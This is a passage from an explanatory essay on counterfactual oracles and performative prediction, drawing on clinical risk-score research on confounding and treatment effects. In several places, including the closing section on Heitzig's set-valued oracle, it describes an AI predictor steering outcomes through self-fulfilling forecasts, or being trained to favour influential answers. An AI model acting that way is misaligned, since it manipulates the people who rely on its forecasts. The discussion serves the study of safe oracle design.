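A manager who follows this rule must sometimes hire the developer who looks slower. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and consider it an important obstacle to using decision markets in practice. It is even harder to believe that an oracle's operators would let a lottery erase a grave warning. Suppose that 60% of the dams an oracle warns about would fail if nobody read the warning. To estimate that figure to within 10 percentage points, the operators would need to erase about 92 warnings, and about 55 of those dams would fail. Erasing warnings less often would spread the failures over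 a longer time but would not reduce the number of failures per training case.

Operators would surely refuse to let the lottery erase a serious warning, and they would probably be right to. But if they override the lottery whenever a warning looks serious, the real erasure rate for serious warnings is zero, whatever the design specifies. That is a structural violation of positivity in the cases where a wrong forecast does the most damage. Doctors create the same kind of violation when they treat every patient who is obviously at high risk.

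*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision maker can avoid the gamble by asking a single expert to recommend an action and paying according to the result. She can then follow the advice every time, but she doesn't learn what the other actions would have led to. Rewarding an oracle for good results would also reward it for its influence, which the counterfactual design is meant to prevent.

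*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) keeps the forecasts but scores them against a *proxy*, a piece of evidence that does not depend on the decision. In the simplest version, the decision maker has her own clue about whether an action will succeed. The experts forecast the clue, she pays them according to its actual value, and then she takes whichever action looks best. In the simulations, the clue is positive two-thirds of the time if the action would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. An expert who gives the action a probability p of success should therefore forecast a positive clue with probability 1/3 + p/3. For example, a 60% forecast of a positive clue corresponds to an 80% chance of success.

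An oracle could forecast an inspector's sealed report on a dam in the same way, and nobody would have to erase a warning. But the operators would still need to know how often dams with a bad report fail if nobody repairs them, because the conversion is sensitive to the report's accuracy. If the clue in the simulations were right three-quarters of the time instead of two-thirds, a forecast of 60% would mean a 70% chance of success, not 80%. The most direct way to measure a report's accuracy is to watch unrepaired dams, but those are the missing cases. Records from before anyone acted on such reports might be good enough, as they were for photon therapy.

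### Questions that come up once

People would probably want to ask a powerful oracle many questions that come up only once, such as whether a particular peace treaty will hold. Positivity is a condition on kinds of case, and a question described in enough detail is the only one of its kind. The lottery can still give that question a 1% chance of erasure, but people get to read the answer only if no erasure occurs, and then there is no erased case of that kind to learn from. Any answer they read to a one-off question must therefore rest on what the oracle learned from other questions.

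Armstrong and O'Rourke's incentive argument doesn't remove this requirement for a system that learns only from erased answers. An oracle that maximizes its expected reward has an incentive to answer correctly even if the lottery has never erased an answer before, because it might erase this one. But the oracle also needs to know what would happen if nobody read the answer, and the incentive doesn't provide that knowledge. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* acknowledges that its diagrams describe an agent that already "knows" its situation, either because its designers built it for that situation or because they trained it beforehand. A system that learns only from erased answers has to get that knowledge from the erasures.

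### Erasing the answer only inside a model

Because real erasures have significant downsides, several designs carry them out only in a model or a hypothetical scenario. These designs then need a substitute for the missing cases.

The twin network in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* is the most abstract of these designs. Its diagram does not specify how to find out what happens in the world where nobody reads the answer, and the paper refers readers elsewhere for a training procedure.

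Causal knowledge could fill this gap. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, a company that would make u without a forecast makes 0.7u + 0.6o after a public forecast of o. Anyone who knows this rule can start from a public forecast of 6 and a profit of 7.8 and work backwards:

u = (7.8 − 0.6 × 6) / 0.7 = 6

No erasure is necessary, but an analyst who doesn't know the rule can't discover all of it from published forecasts, even by varying them. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and a forecast of 10 leads to 10.2, so each extra point of forecast adds 0.6. At that rate, a forecast of 0 would lead to a profit of 4.2. But publishing a forecast of 0 is different from publishing nothing, and the company makes 6 when nothing is published. The published cases would look the same if it made 4.2 or 7 without a forecast.

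Erasing a single forecast would show that the company makes 6 when its forecast goes unread, and dividing 4.2 by 6 gives the missing 0.7. The analyst could then work out the unread profit of each of the 26 companies from its published forecasts, but only if they all follow the same rule. They do in the toy market because Armstrong and O'Rourke built it that way. Under that condition, erasing one unimportant forecast would be enough to learn about companies whose forecasts nobody would be willing to erase.

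In the planning world of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a learned model must predict what would happen if users saw a blank screen. The paper notes that blank screens would never occur naturally in the system's records, which is a structural violation of positivity. It describes real erasures as a form of exploration, or actions a learning system takes to gather information. As an alternative, it suggests using times when people saw the answer to a different question. If investors asked only about company 7 in April, their screens showed nothing about company 20, so company 20's April profit shows what happens without a forecast. This doesn't require blanking any screens, and it could also help with one-off questions, since the records cover long periods before anyone asked them.

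The suggestion works only if the forecast for company 7 has no effect on company 20 and any earlier forecasts for company 20 have worn off. People also choose what to ask about. If engineers ask about the dams that worry them, the dams they don't ask about will be safer on average, and an oracle that learns from those will underestimate the danger. The operators could instead choose at random which of the engineers' questions to pass on to the oracle, but this would leave some worrying dams without a forecast, just as an erasure does.

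In Hubinger and colleagues' proposal, a user asks a language model to predict a world in which a random number has told people to ignore the model's output. The model has no such cases to learn from, so it has to rely on its training text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model's own predictions have never influenced this text, so training on it doesn't reward the model for taking its influence into account. But the text also has no examples of a prediction that should have influenced the world and didn't, so training doesn't reward the model for ignoring its influence either. Either behaviour would fit the text equally well. They conclude that the model's behaviour depends on how it generalizes, and that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, it could do anything in unfamiliar situations.

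The training text resembles the photon patients of 2007 to 2017 in that all of it dates from before the model's introduction, so it contains plenty of outcomes that the model did not influence. However, the medical analysts choose which treatment their formula refers to, whereas the user of a language model can only describe a scenario and hope that the model interprets it as intended. People could give the model real examples by making the promise, drawing the numbers and ignoring the output when the draw requires it, but they would then be erasing answers again.

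Causal knowledge is most convincing when a forecast can affect the outcome in only one way. Suppose a warning about a dam affects the outcome only by leading engineers to repair it. In the earlier example, the chance of failure without a forecast was 60%. Structural tests could provide the 80% chance that an unrepaired dam fails, and maintenance records from before the oracle could provide the one-in-four chance of a repair. Those two figures give the 60% without erasing any warnings. A forecast that a bank will collapse is much harder to handle this way, because depositors, lenders and regulators may all react to it and to one another.

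Operators could test a causal model on routine questions, where erasures do little harm, before relying on it for serious ones. This test would have the same weakness as checking the photon model only on patients the formula had not selected for protons. For example, investors' reactions to a profit forecast may reveal very little about how a town would react to learning that its dam is likely to fail.

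## Confounding: when the unaffected cases were not chosen at random

Even where many patients go untreated, they may be the wrong patients to learn from. Every clinic has some patients who had a score but no treatment, and if they could replace a holdout set, nobody would have to go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues rule out this substitution because two patients with the same score can look very different to their doctor.

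### Same score, different patients

Suppose 1,000 patients all have a risk score of 50%, and half of them would in fact fall ill without treatment. Half of the 1,000 are frail, with an untreated risk of 70%, and the other half are robust, with an untreated risk of 30%. The score leaves out frailty, but doctors can see it, and they treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones.

| | Patients | Treated | Untreated | Untreated who fall ill |
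|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 500 | 400 | 100 | 70 |
| Robust | 500 | 100 | 400 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 190 |

Of the 500 untreated patients, 190 (38%) fall ill. An analyst who refits the score to them will lower it from 50% to 38%. Positivity holds, because some frail and some robust patients go untreated. Exchangeability fails, because four in five of the untreated are robust. If only patients with a score could get the treatment, a random holdout set of patients without scores would go untreated. About half of them would be frail, and about 50% would fall ill.

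If the clinic recorded frailty, analysts can correct the figure. Only one frail patient in five goes untreated, so each gets a weight of 5. Four robust patients in five go untreated, so each gets a weight of 1.25. The weighted risk is

(70 × 5 + 120 × 1.25) / (100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25) = 500 / 1,000 = 50%

If the clinic didn't record frailty, no analysis of its data can recover the 50%. Suppose the drug halves everyone's risk. Then 155 of the 500 treated patients fall ill, and the records show a risk of 31% with the drug and 38% without it. The records would be the same if every patient had an untreated risk of 38%, doctors treated people at random and the drug cut risk by only 18%.

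Collecting more of the same data doesn't correct this bias. With 500 untreated patients, the 95% margin of error around the 38% is about 4 points. With 500,000 it is about a tenth of a point, but the estimate is still 12 points too low. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms can't solve a causal problem in cancer models.

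Analysts need data on the variables that affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In one example, lung cancer patients receive either surgery or radiotherapy. Age affects both the choice of treatment and survival, so analysts must account for it. A genetic variant might also affect survival, but if researchers measured it only for their study, doctors couldn't have used it to choose a treatment, so it causes no confounding. Analysts can't directly adjust for a factor that affected both the doctors' choice and survival if nobody recorded it.

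Some methods try to compensate for a missing variable. One uses *proxies*, recorded traces of the variable, such as a history of falls when frailty itself was not recorded. Another uses an *instrument*, something that affects the outcome only through its effect on treatment, such as a doctor's general readiness to prescribe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect such methods to reduce the error from the missing variable but not necessarily eliminate it, since the methods' assumptions may not hold exactly.

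Analysts can also calculate how far off their estimate might be. In the frailty example, the records alone are consistent with any untreated risk from 19% to 69%. The risk is 19% if none of the treated patients would have fallen ill without the drug, and 69% if all of them would have. Assuming that the drug never makes anyone ill raises the lower limit to 34.5%. The range includes the true risk but is too wide to guide treatment.

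### Skewed samples and mislabelled outcomes

Influence can bias the data in two ways. *Selection* occurs when analysts keep only uninfluenced outcomes, but those outcomes come from an unrepresentative group. The 38% above is an example, since no drug affected any of those 500 patients. *Contamination* occurs when analysts count influenced outcomes as uninfluenced. If they ignored treatment and used all 1,000 patients, they would find 345 cases (190 + 155), or 34.5%.

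Confounding and contamination both make the risk look too low here, but they need different remedies. Reweighting by frailty doesn't correct for contamination, because the sample of 1,000 already has the right mix of patients. For that, the analysts need a record of who took the drug and an estimate of how much it helped. Choosing the held-out patients at random doesn't prevent contamination either, because they can still get the drug under usual care.

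Removing the influenced cases can replace contamination with selection bias. When analysts drop the 500 treated patients, the estimate moves from 34.5% to 38%, and the remaining error comes entirely from which patients are left. In an extreme case, an entire group is removed. Sperrin and colleagues recall a hospital where pneumonia patients with asthma did better than those without it, because staff sent them straight to intensive care. A model that ignores the intensive care treats asthma as protective, but dropping everyone who went straight there would remove all the asthma patients.

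### Statins that start later

Anyone building a ten-year risk score must decide how to handle treatment drop-in, meaning treatment that begins after the prediction. Suppose a man starts a statin in year three. Keeping his full record mixes the statin's effect into the data. Excluding him introduces what *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* calls a "healthy survivor" bias, because patients who go untreated for ten years tend to be those who stayed healthy. Analysts could instead use his record only up to the day he starts the drug. But that assumes he was at no greater risk than others who looked like him at the outset, which is false if his doctor prescribed the statin because his blood pressure had risen.

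Putting later blood pressure into the risk score wouldn't solve this. A doctor doesn't know a patient's future blood pressure when making the prediction. And if a treatment works partly by improving a risk factor, a model that holds the risk factor fixed leaves out that part of the benefit.

A *marginal structural model* uses the later measurements only to weight patients. Let Aₖ be 1 if a patient is on the drug in year k and 0 otherwise, let aₖ be what happened to this particular patient, and let Xₖ be the risk factors recorded that year. The patient's weight is a product over the years:

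∏ P(Aₖ = aₖ | earlier treatment, X₀) / P(Aₖ = aₖ | earlier treatment, X₀, …, Xₖ)

The numerator of a patient's weight is the probability of the treatment he actually received, given his starting data and earlier treatment. The denominator is the same probability given everything recorded by then. Suppose a man had a 90% chance of staying off statins based on his starting data, but only a 45% chance once his blood pressure rose. If he does stay off them, his weight is 0.90/0.45 = 2, so he also represents a similar man who started them. Analysts then fit a model to the weighted patients, with starting risk factors and treatment as inputs, and set treatment to zero to get the untreated risk.

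The 2018 researchers tested this on simulated patients, 10,000 at a time, with one risk factor (such as cholesterol) and one treatment, each recorded at two times. Treatment at either time halved the odds of illness, and 20% of patients fell ill overall. In one scenario, a random half of the patients received treatment in a trial, and a tenth of those later stopped taking it. In two others, doctors treated 50% or 20% of patients at each time, and a one-unit rise in the risk factor doubled a patient's odds of treatment. The researchers also varied how much treatment lowered the risk factor, and repeated each version 1,000 times. They checked the predictions against 100,000 simulated patients who never received treatment, which no ordinary clinic could do.

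In the trial scenario, a model that included starting treatment as an input did as well as the weighted model. When doctors chose whom to treat, every model except the weighted one underestimated the risk without treatment. The table shows how many patients would have qualified for treatment under each model at a threshold of 40%, when doctors had treated half of the patients and treatment did not change the risk factor.

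| Model | Patients with a predicted risk above 40% |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Leaves out patients treated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes starting treatment as an input | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

QRISK3's developers used the second approach, which in this simulation finds only about half of the patients who should get treatment. The error shrinks when fewer patients are on treatment, as with statins. The simulation also favored the weighted model, because the simulated doctors decided whom to treat using only the recorded risk factor. It doesn't test what happens when doctors act on something unrecorded.

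In the English patient records, when an ordinary model predicted a 10% risk, outcomes among patients who never started a statin suggested a risk of about 11%. The weighted model removed this gap and put 26.2% of patients above the 10% treatment threshold, compared with 22.6% for the ordinary model.

Statins can't explain most of the difference between the models. Few patients started one, and the weighted model estimated that a statin cut the yearly odds of disease by about 10%, which is too small an effect in too few people to raise the average predicted risk by a tenth. The weighted model also corrected for patients who dropped out of the records, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison used only people who never started a statin, a group the researchers had warned was likely to be healthier than average, so a model that predicts well for them may not predict well for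 everyone.

### Borrowing the effect from trials

Xu and colleagues do not need to know why doctors prescribed the drug. In the frailty example, suppose trials have shown that the drug halves risk. The treated patients' 31% risk would then have been 62% without the drug. Averaging that with the 38% risk among the untreated patients gives an overall untreated risk of 50%, even though nobody recorded who was frail.

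Xu and colleagues assume that statins cut risk by 25%. Their formula lets risk change over time, but if a man's yearly risk is constant, a year on the drug carries the same risk as nine months without it. A man who starts a statin after four years and has a heart attack after eight would then have had it after seven without the drug. People who started statins had more cardiovascular disease than people who didn't, despite the drug, so doctors were clearly not prescribing at random. After the correction, high cholesterol predicted disease somewhat more strongly, as expected if high cholesterol often leads to a prescription. The share of men above the 10% threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1%, and the share of women from 33.5% to 34.8%.

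If the trial effect doesn't hold for the patients in the records, the error can be large. Suppose the drug in the frailty example halves risk only in robust patients, the kind trials tend to recruit, and cuts it by a fifth in frail ones. About 48% of the treated patients fall ill. Doubling that to undo the assumed halving gives 96%, and the estimate for the whole group is then 67% instead of 50%. Xu and colleagues accept a milder version of this problem. Their records showed prescriptions but not whether patients took the pills, and they expect the average benefit to be smaller than 25%.

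Sperrin and colleagues recommend using the trial method alongside methods that estimate the effect from patient records, because the two depend on different assumptions. For statins, trials give a 25% cut in risk, while the marginal structural model gives about 10%. Patients who stopped taking their pills would explain some of this difference, and so would confounding. The 2018 model's risk factors did not include cholesterol or smoking, both of which doctors consider before prescribing a statin. If the people who started statins were at higher risk for reasons missing from the data, the drug would look weaker than it is.

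### Forecasts that people ignored

None of these papers discusses oracles, but the two faults can arise with any predictor whose answers affect outcomes.

| Fault | In the clinic | With an AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Learning only from patients who stayed untreated | Learning only from forecasts that people ignored |
| Contamination | Counting patients who began a statin as untreated | Treating outcomes that earlier forecasts changed as uninfluenced |

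An oracle's operators who didn't want to erase answers might train it on forecasts that people read and then ignored. Suppose the oracle gives each of 1,000 dams a 50% chance of failing if nobody repairs it, which is right on average. Engineers who have visited the dams know that half have cracks, and they repair 80% of the cracked dams and 20% of the sound ones. If 70% of cracked dams and 30% of sound ones fail without repair, the same risks as for the frail and robust patients, then 38% of the unrepaired dams fail. Training on those dams would teach the oracle to understate the risk of leaving a dam unrepaired.

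The bias can also go the other way. If lenders ignore some warnings because the companies are beyond saving, the companies with ignored warnings will fail more often than the rest.

Correcting this with weights would require knowing why people ignored each forecast. Medical records contain at least some of a doctor's reasons, but a public forecast may have thousands of readers who never record theirs. It is also hard to tell whether readers really ignored a forecast. A manager might dismiss a pessimistic forecast in public but quietly cut spending because of it, so the forecast would still affect the outcome.

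The oracle's answer also affects whether people ignore it. Forecasts that people act on then carry no penalty, however wrong they are, like warnings under a filter that never erases them. Training would therefore favour forecasts that influence people, the opposite of what the operators wanted.

### Archives that earlier forecasts shaped

Contamination is likely in any large archive of past events, because people have been acting on predictions for a long time. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives the example of Zillow, an American property website whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. A model trained on those sales learns to predict prices in a market where buyers and sellers have read Zillow's estimates. This is fine for someone selling a house in that market, but not for someone who wants to know what houses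 would sell for without the estimates.

A language model's own predictions have never influenced its training text, but other predictors' outputs may well have, just as older QRISK scores probably influenced QRISK3's data. The next model's training text may also include events that this model influenced.

Keeping the older, uninfluenced data in the archive slows the damage but doesn't stop it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, company 20 makes 6 in a year with no forecast. If an oracle then publishes the average of all past profits each year, its first four forecasts are 6, 6.9, 7.38 and 7.69. Once the archive holds ten years of profits, the forecast is about 8.5 and still rising toward the self-consistent value of 10.5.

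Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, which trains each predictor on a fixed dataset, so a predictor's output cannot affect the data used in that run. But people may later observe outcomes that its predictions changed and add them to a larger dataset for the next training run. If the next predictor treated these outcomes as unaffected by earlier predictions, the result would be naive updating spread over several runs.

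Bengio and colleagues' design has a way to avoid this. Their formal model includes published predictions as possible causes of later events, and it lets one predictor's answers affect the data used to train its successors. The predictor must also learn to predict what would happen if the system published a particular number. The training data need to include the forecasts as well as the outcomes. If the archive shows that company 20 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, a successor could in principle attribute part of the 7.8 to the forecast, but it would have no particular basis for doing so if the archive showed only the 7.8.

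Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor the effects of its answers by deliberately setting up toy situations in which a prediction affects an outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. These would be influenced cases with a known cause. But people's responses in a toy situation may be a poor guide to how investors or governments would respond to a serious forecast.

Confounding would remain even if this predictor were perfect. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which weighs each explanation by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. In the frailty example, with frailty unrecorded, two explanations fit equally well. Either the untreated risk is 50% and doctors favour frail patients for treatment, or the untreated risk is 38% and doctors treat at random. If both were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior estimate is 44%, the average of the two,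 however many patients the clinic adds.

Bengio and colleagues give favouring explanations with shorter descriptions as an example of a suitable starting point. That could push the answer toward 38%, since a world of identical patients and random treatment is simpler to describe. Evidence from elsewhere that doctors tend to treat frail patients first would push it back toward 50%, and a predictor trained on a broad archive would probably have such evidence. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the posterior, and that whether the data are good enough is a separate question. They also require that nobody has selected the data with hostile intent, but confounding can arise simply because doctors use their judgment about whom to treat.

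### Learning from published forecasts

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when past data can reveal the effect of predictions, without any experiment. They want to know

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

*Predicting from predictions* estimates the average outcome for cases with features x if the published forecast is ŷ, whatever formula produced that forecast. The method trains a second model that takes both the features and the published forecast as inputs. Analysts can then enter a different forecast to estimate outcomes under a new predictor.

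Suppose each extra point of forecast changes the outcome by α points, and a new predictor's forecasts differ from the old one's by a root mean square of d. A model that leaves out the forecast and is trained on the old predictor's data will then have an extra squared error of α²d² once the new predictor is in use. In the toy market, α is 0.6, so if the old forecast was 6 and the new one is 8, the extra squared error is 0.36 × 4 = 1.44.

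Recording the forecasts is necessary for estimating their effect on outcomes, but it is usually not enough. Most predictors always give the same forecast for the same features, so the data never show what would have happened with a different forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect can't be determined from such data without further assumptions.

Doctors treat some frail patients and not others, so positivity holds, but their reasons may be unrecorded, which can confound the comparison. When a formula produces the forecast, analysts have all its inputs, so the forecast itself isn't confounded. But the formula always gives identical cases the same forecast, so positivity fails completely.

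Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find three situations in which the effect can be recovered.

- *Random forecasts.* If the predictor adds random noise to its forecasts, similar cases get different forecasts and analysts can compare them. This works for any forecast that had some chance of appearing. Lenders can't easily do it, since they would have to set interest rates partly at random.
- *A predictor more complex than the world it predicts.* Suppose the outcome depends on x directly along a straight line, but the forecast is a curve, x² + x. Any curvature in the outcomes must then have come from the forecast. If the outcomes follow 2.5x + 0.5x², each point of forecast adds half a point to the outcome.
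- *Forecasts with only a few possible values.* If a predictor labels people only "high risk" or "low risk", analysts can compare people just above and just below the cutoff, who are otherwise nearly the same.

The second and third depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the second, the direct effect of x might be 2.5x + 0.5x², with no influence from the forecast, and the data would look identical. In the third, the comparison is reliable only near the cutoff. Suppose statins cut risk by a quarter, and half of the people with a QRISK3 score of 10% or more take one while nobody below 10% does. At the cutoff, the share who fall ill drops by about 1.25 points. To apply this estimate to everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues must assume that a label changes the outcome by the same amount whatever a person's features. But among people whose risk is 30%, the drop would be 3.75 points,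 three times as large.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on American census data about income, with simulated effects of predictions. Adding the forecast as an input made the second model worse at predicting outcomes under a new predictor when none of the three conditions held, but the model predicted well when any one of them did. The simulated effects were built to satisfy the assumptions, so the test doesn't show how often real readers satisfy them. The researchers advise using the method for small changes to a predictor and being careful with large ones. A later overview, *Performative Prediction*, still describes separating these effects as an important obstacle in practice.

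An oracle's designers care about a large change, from a published forecast to none at all. In the toy market, the operators could not learn from published forecasts alone what a company earns when nobody has read one. To learn this by the first of the three routes, they would have to include "no forecast" among the outputs that the system sometimes chooses at random, which amounts to an erasure event.

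## When the uninfluenced forecast is the wrong one to ask for

Even if analysts solve all these problems and can tell a doctor exactly how likely each patient is to fall ill without treatment, she may still not know whom to treat. Suppose two patients each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without a drug, and the drug would lower one patient's risk to 10% and the other's to 18%. If the side effects are as bad as a 5-point rise in risk, only the first patient should take it, but the doctor can't tell which patient that is from their untreated risks, which are identical.

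Treatment thresholds such as NICE's 10% avoid this difficulty. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, note that such rules rely on the common finding that people at higher risk gain more from treatment, while the harms and costs stay fixed or rise more slowly. If a statin cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, a man at 20% gains 5 percentage points and a man at 8% gains 2, so ranking them by untreated risk also ranks them by benefit. The two rankings may differ if the drug works better in some people than in others.

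Accurate forecasts can also fail to help because nobody does anything useful with them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on the pupils' success. By contrast, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they support Liu and colleagues' view that people should judge a predictor by its results, as they would any other policy change. Forecasting the benefit of each option doesn't guarantee success either. In one pilot, caseworkers could see which job programme was likely to help each client most, but they largely ignored this information.

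### Risk under each option

The doctor needs each patient's risk under every option she is considering. Statisticians call this *prediction under intervention* and write it as

E[Y(a) | X = x]

Here *a* can be "no drug", "statin", "stop smoking" or a combination. Untreated risk is the risk when *a* is "no drug". The benefit of an option is the difference between two of these risks, so the doctor needs at least two to calculate it.

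Lin and colleagues compared three ways to estimate them, using data on 453,451 people aged 30 to 74 from PREDICT, a New Zealand study that enrols people when their family doctor assesses their heart risk. The outcome was hospital admission or death from cardiovascular disease within five years.

- *Changing the inputs*: take an ordinary risk model, switch "smoker" to "ex-smoker" and read off the new risk. This has no causal justification, but the researchers think it is common in practice.
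- *Estimating from the records*: compare people who made the change within two years with people who didn't, weighting them to make the two groups alike.
- *Borrowing the effect*: multiply each person's risk by an effect from published research.

The table gives the average relative risk for each method. A relative risk of 0.73 means the intervention cuts risk by 27%, and a value above 1 means it raises risk.

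| Intervention | Changing the inputs | Estimating from the records | Borrowing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood-pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods give similar results for smoking, with the median smoker's risk falling from 3.9% to between 2.5% and 2.8%. For blood-pressure drugs, their results differ enough to change whether a patient should take them. For a patient with a 4% risk, the predicted risk on the drugs is 2.9% using the borrowed effect and 4.6% using the effect estimated from the records.

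Lin and colleagues consider an increase implausible and blame confounding, since doctors prescribe these drugs to people already in danger. Chance may also play a part. Only 110,250 people had a follow-up visit within two years, and the 95% confidence interval for the record-based estimate runs from 0.69 to 1.62, which includes the borrowed 0.73. The same method's interval for smoking runs from 0.20 to 1.20, so the agreement for smoking is weaker than it looks. But chance can't explain everything, because switching the model's input to "on blood-pressure drugs" without also lowering the blood pressure gives a relative risk of 1.41, with an interval of only 1.30 to 1.52.

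As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, all three methods start from risk under usual care instead of untreated risk. In the earlier example, the drug cuts risk from 50% to 10%, multiplying it by 0.2. Applying that multiplier to the usual-care risk of 42% gives 8.4%, below the correct 10%, because some of the patients counted in the 42% had already benefited from the drug.

The record-based and borrowed effects are also the same for everyone in relative terms. Two patients who start at 20% therefore get the same predicted benefit, even if treatment would lower one's risk to 10% and the other's to 18%. To tell them apart, analysts would need something like a trial's data on individual patients to fit separate models to the treated and the untreated.

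### Jane's second visit

Treatment may change the measurements used in a patient's risk score before the next assessment. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this problem using the records of 4 million people in the UK. Their example is Jane, a hypothetical 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, wrongly implying that the drugs raise her risk. Fixing the drugs' effect at a published value gives 17.3% without them and 12.8% with them.

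Jane takes the drugs, and three months later her blood pressure is 120. The same model now estimates her risk on the drugs at 11.1%, although the only change is the improvement the drugs were supposed to bring. It counts part of the benefit twice, once because she is on the drugs and again because her blood pressure is lower. The simplest remedy is to keep using her blood pressure from before treatment. Her estimated risk is then 13.0% with the drugs and 17.5% without them at both visits.

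This becomes unwieldy when there are many possible treatments, so the researchers' next model describes each treatment by what it does to blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. Each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the rate of disease by 1.025, so a 20-point drop multiplies it by 1/1.025²⁰, or about 0.61. A doctor can then compare drugs, diets and combinations of them. The model assumes that two treatments that lower blood pressure by the same amount prevent the same amount of disease by doing so.

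Fixing several effects at published values made this model less accurate. The average gap between predicted and observed risk (the *integrated calibration index*) was 0.005, or half a percentage point, compared with 0.001 for the simpler models. Sperrin and colleagues reduced it to 0.001 by splitting the model in two. An ordinary prediction model estimates the risk at the first visit, and a causal model handles only the changes after that. Jane's predicted risk starts at 16.9% and would fall to 12.6% with a statin, or to 10.7% if drugs lowered her blood pressure to 120.

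The average gap was only half a percentage point, but it mostly reflects people at low risk, since the median age in these records was about 35. Jane's starting risk, by contrast, was 18.7%. In the less accurate model, one person in ten had a gap of at least 1.4 points.

The calibration figures don't show that the treatment effects are right. As in Xu and colleagues' test for statins, the researchers constructed the unobserved outcomes from the same published effects that they had built into the models. They also tried a check that uses only people who kept to a given plan and weights them to represent everyone else. The two-part model looked miscalibrated on this check, but a few people had such large weights that the result is hard to trust, which is a positivity problem. Treatment effects estimated in the same way came out reversed, which suggests confounding too.

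An oracle that gives repeated warnings could make the same mistake as Jane's model, though this is an inference from the clinical case. Suppose engineers respond to a warning about a dam by lowering the water, which cuts the chance of failure from 80% to 40%. If the next forecast starts from the new water level and then halves the risk again because a warning is in force, it will be 20% instead of the correct 40%.

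### Once someone has read the answer

For an AI oracle, the equivalent of untreated risk is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read its answer. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects to asking for this forecast. People who ask for it know that its premise, "assuming I never learn this answer", will be false once they read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the forecast describes a situation they are not in. People consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it, so Heitzig sees no reason to remove the influence.

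His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. In his worked version, a public forecast of p leads to a chance of success of

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

| Public forecast | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 30.8% |
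| 75% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% |

If no answer is given, the chance is 40%, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 40%. Once the founder and her investors had read that answer, the chance would fall to about 31%.

Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast leads to an even lower probability, and a slightly higher one to an even higher probability. We can't choose between 10% and 90% on accuracy, since both come true and have an expected squared error of 0.09. But the choice matters enormously to the founder, and her question doesn't specify how to make it. Heitzig therefore regards choosing as an act, and worries that a capable system could learn to choose whichever answer leads to outcomes it favours.

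There can be far more than three self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor publishes any chance of an upward move from 25% to 75%, that becomes the true chance. Suppose the predictor always announces 75% when the number is below some target and 25% when it is above. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they also drive the number toward the target.

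### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, picked by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle publishes the set C. A natural first requirement is that f(C) lie within C, but "10%", "90%" and "anything from 0% to 100%" all meet it, so the oracle would still have a choice.

His actual requirement is stricter. A reader might take only part of the set seriously and act as if that part were the whole answer. The set must contain exactly the results that such readings can produce:

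C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set always exists, because enlarging a set never removes possible readings.

The smallest set starts with 40%, because giving no answer leads to a 40% chance of success. Publishing 40% leads to 31%, so that goes in too. Publishing 31% alone leads to 23%, and publishing both leads to 27%, so those also go in. Repeating this eventually adds every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The set leaves out 80% and 90% because the results fall from 40% toward 10% and never cross the 80% threshold. A founder who read the set would not learn that a forecast of 90% would also have come true.

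A variant of the rule requires the set to include every self-consistent forecast, which gives a range from 10% to 90%. This treats the three forecasts equally but gives the founder very little information. In Heitzig's example, the uncertainty unsettles her, and her chance of success is about 41%, close to what it would have been with no answer.

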